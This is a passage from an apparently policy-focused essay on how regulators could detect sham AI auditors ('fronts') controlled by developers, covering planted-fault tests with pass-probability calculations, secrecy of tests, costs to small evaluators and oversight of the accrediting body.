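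A front could delete such messages, so the inspectors would also need the developer's copies. The July bill would make both sides keep the full report and its supporting materials for five years and show them to the government on request. The bill would be safer if it listed drafts, comments and messages, because a lawyer might argue that these aren't supporting materials.

Finally, a different team should repeat part of the work. Back-checks like these helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. At Larchmere, the team could rerun 20 of the 100 attempts to tamper with logs and then try 20 of its own. If the repeated attempts gave the same results but the monitor missed most of the new ones, the original tests may have been too easy. That might be because Larchmere's staff were unimaginative, so the inspectors would look again at who chose the original tests.

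### Planting faults

An accreditor can also hide known faults in a system and see whether the auditor reports them. Suppose it plants five before Larchmere arrives. For one of them, the logs might show that the monitor was off for a weekend. Larchmere passes if its report mentions at least three. If an auditor reports each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

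10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

Even with only five faults, an auditor that reports each with probability 0.8 passes about 94% of the time, while one that reports each with probability 0.1 passes about 0.9% of the time.

Failing the test doesn't prove that an auditor is a front. Suppose 5 of 100 auditors are fronts that report faults at the lower rate, and the other 95 report them at the higher rate. On average, about 5 fronts and 5.5 honest auditors fail, so slightly more than half of those who fail are honest. If everyone who failed took a second test with new faults, nearly all the fronts would fail again, but an average of only 0.3 honest auditors would. This assumes that the two results are independent, but an honest auditor that is bad at reading logs might fail both tests for the same reason. A failure should therefore lead to an inspection before anyone revokes a licence.

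#### If the front knows

A front that recognises the test can report all five faults and pass. One that recognises only half of its tests still passes about half of the time. The accreditor therefore has to keep the test secret, which is difficult because it normally needs the developer's help to plant faults in the developer's system. If the developer controls the auditor, the auditor will learn about the test too.

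The accreditor could swear two or three of the developer's engineers to secrecy, with penalties for telling anyone. This might work for a dependent auditor but is risky with a front, because the developer's managers have a strong reason to find out. The accreditor could also invent a client, as the journalists did with the hip implant. But a fake startup would only convince auditors that accept small clients, and a front that works for a single large AI developer would turn it down.

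A better method may be to use real faults that the developer doesn't yet know about. A government evaluator or a second audit team might find five problems and tell only the accreditor. If Larchmere's staff found them too, the developer would learn about them from Larchmere's draft, and the accreditor could check whether the final version still included them. The test couldn't use urgent faults, because leaving people in danger to test an auditor would be indefensible. The evaluators would also need to be better than the auditor at finding problems, or at least good at finding different ones.

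#### From finding a fault to publishing it

The test must cover the final report, because a front can employ excellent testers. Suppose Larchmere's staff find each fault with a probability of 0.9, but the developer lets only one finding in nine into the report. Larchmere would pass more than 99% of the time if inspectors graded its working notes, but less than 1% of the time if they graded its report, where each fault has only a 0.1 chance of appearing. If a fault is missing from both the notes and the report, the cause may be a lack of skill or time. If it is in the notes but not in the report, somebody removed it, and the inspectors can ask who did so.

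An auditor might withhold a finding for a good reason, such as protecting a security secret. The finding should then appear in a confidential annex or as a marked redaction, and the accreditor would count it as reported.

Invented faults would also mislead the public about the developer if they appeared in the published report. The July bill suggests a solution. When the verifier sends its signed report to the government, the accreditor could record which faults the report describes, reveal the test and have the invented ones removed before the developer publishes it.

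### What this would cost, and whom it would exclude

An inspection this thorough is expensive. A £60,000 inspection would take 3% of Larchmere's annual income of £2 million, but 30% of the income of a two-person evaluator earning £200,000 a year. Under both the June and July texts, verifiers would also have to submit detailed plans before earning anything, and the June draft would charge them application and renewal fees. These costs hardly matter to a firm like Accenture, but they could drive out small nonprofits, some of which have fewer commercial ties to developers than the large firms do.

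A public fund or a levy on developers could pay for inspections, so that an evaluator's size wouldn't matter. The licensing office could also demand less from an evaluator that does one narrow kind of test, and avoid requiring a large office or permanent staff. Independence is the one requirement it shouldn't relax for small firms, because a front can be small too. Desai makes a similar point about smaller developers, who might go without outside audits if these became too expensive.

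The July bill would also let a licensed verifier subcontract part of its work to specialists. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier, and the verifier would have to name them in its application. Otherwise, a developer could control the subcontractor that ran the important tests without having to control the licensed firm.

Few clients would be left to share the fixed costs. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would need a licensed verifier under the July bill. If each hired one and the government licensed ten, at least five verifiers would have no such work. Licensing only five would leave developers little choice and make each verifier hard to replace.

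### Who checks the accreditor

A shortage of auditors also puts pressure on the accreditor not to revoke licences. Suppose all five verifiers are busy and an inspection suggests that one is a front. Revoking its licence might leave a developer unable to meet its legal duties, and the developer would complain. The EU faced a similar problem when it had too few notified bodies, and it gave manufacturers more time. An AI regulator could do the same, or keep a small team of its own to take over an audit for a few months.

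The accreditor may also depend on the auditors financially. If ten auditors fund its whole budget in equal shares, it would lose a tenth of its income by closing one. Competing accreditors would make this worse, because an auditor could leave a strict accreditor before it finished investigating. A single accreditor with a fixed government budget avoids both problems, but developers could still lobby the government or hire the accreditor's best inspectors. Its staff therefore need waiting periods and bans on holding shares at least as strict as those for auditors.

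The July bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry and what keeps new ones out. This would provide a useful outside view, but the GAO could learn more by testing the licensing office. In 2010, GAO investigators submitted 20 fictitious products to Energy Star, the government's label for efficient appliances, and got 15 approved, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. They could apply for a licence for an invented AI auditor, with a developer's money hidden behind two other companies, and see whether the office finds it.
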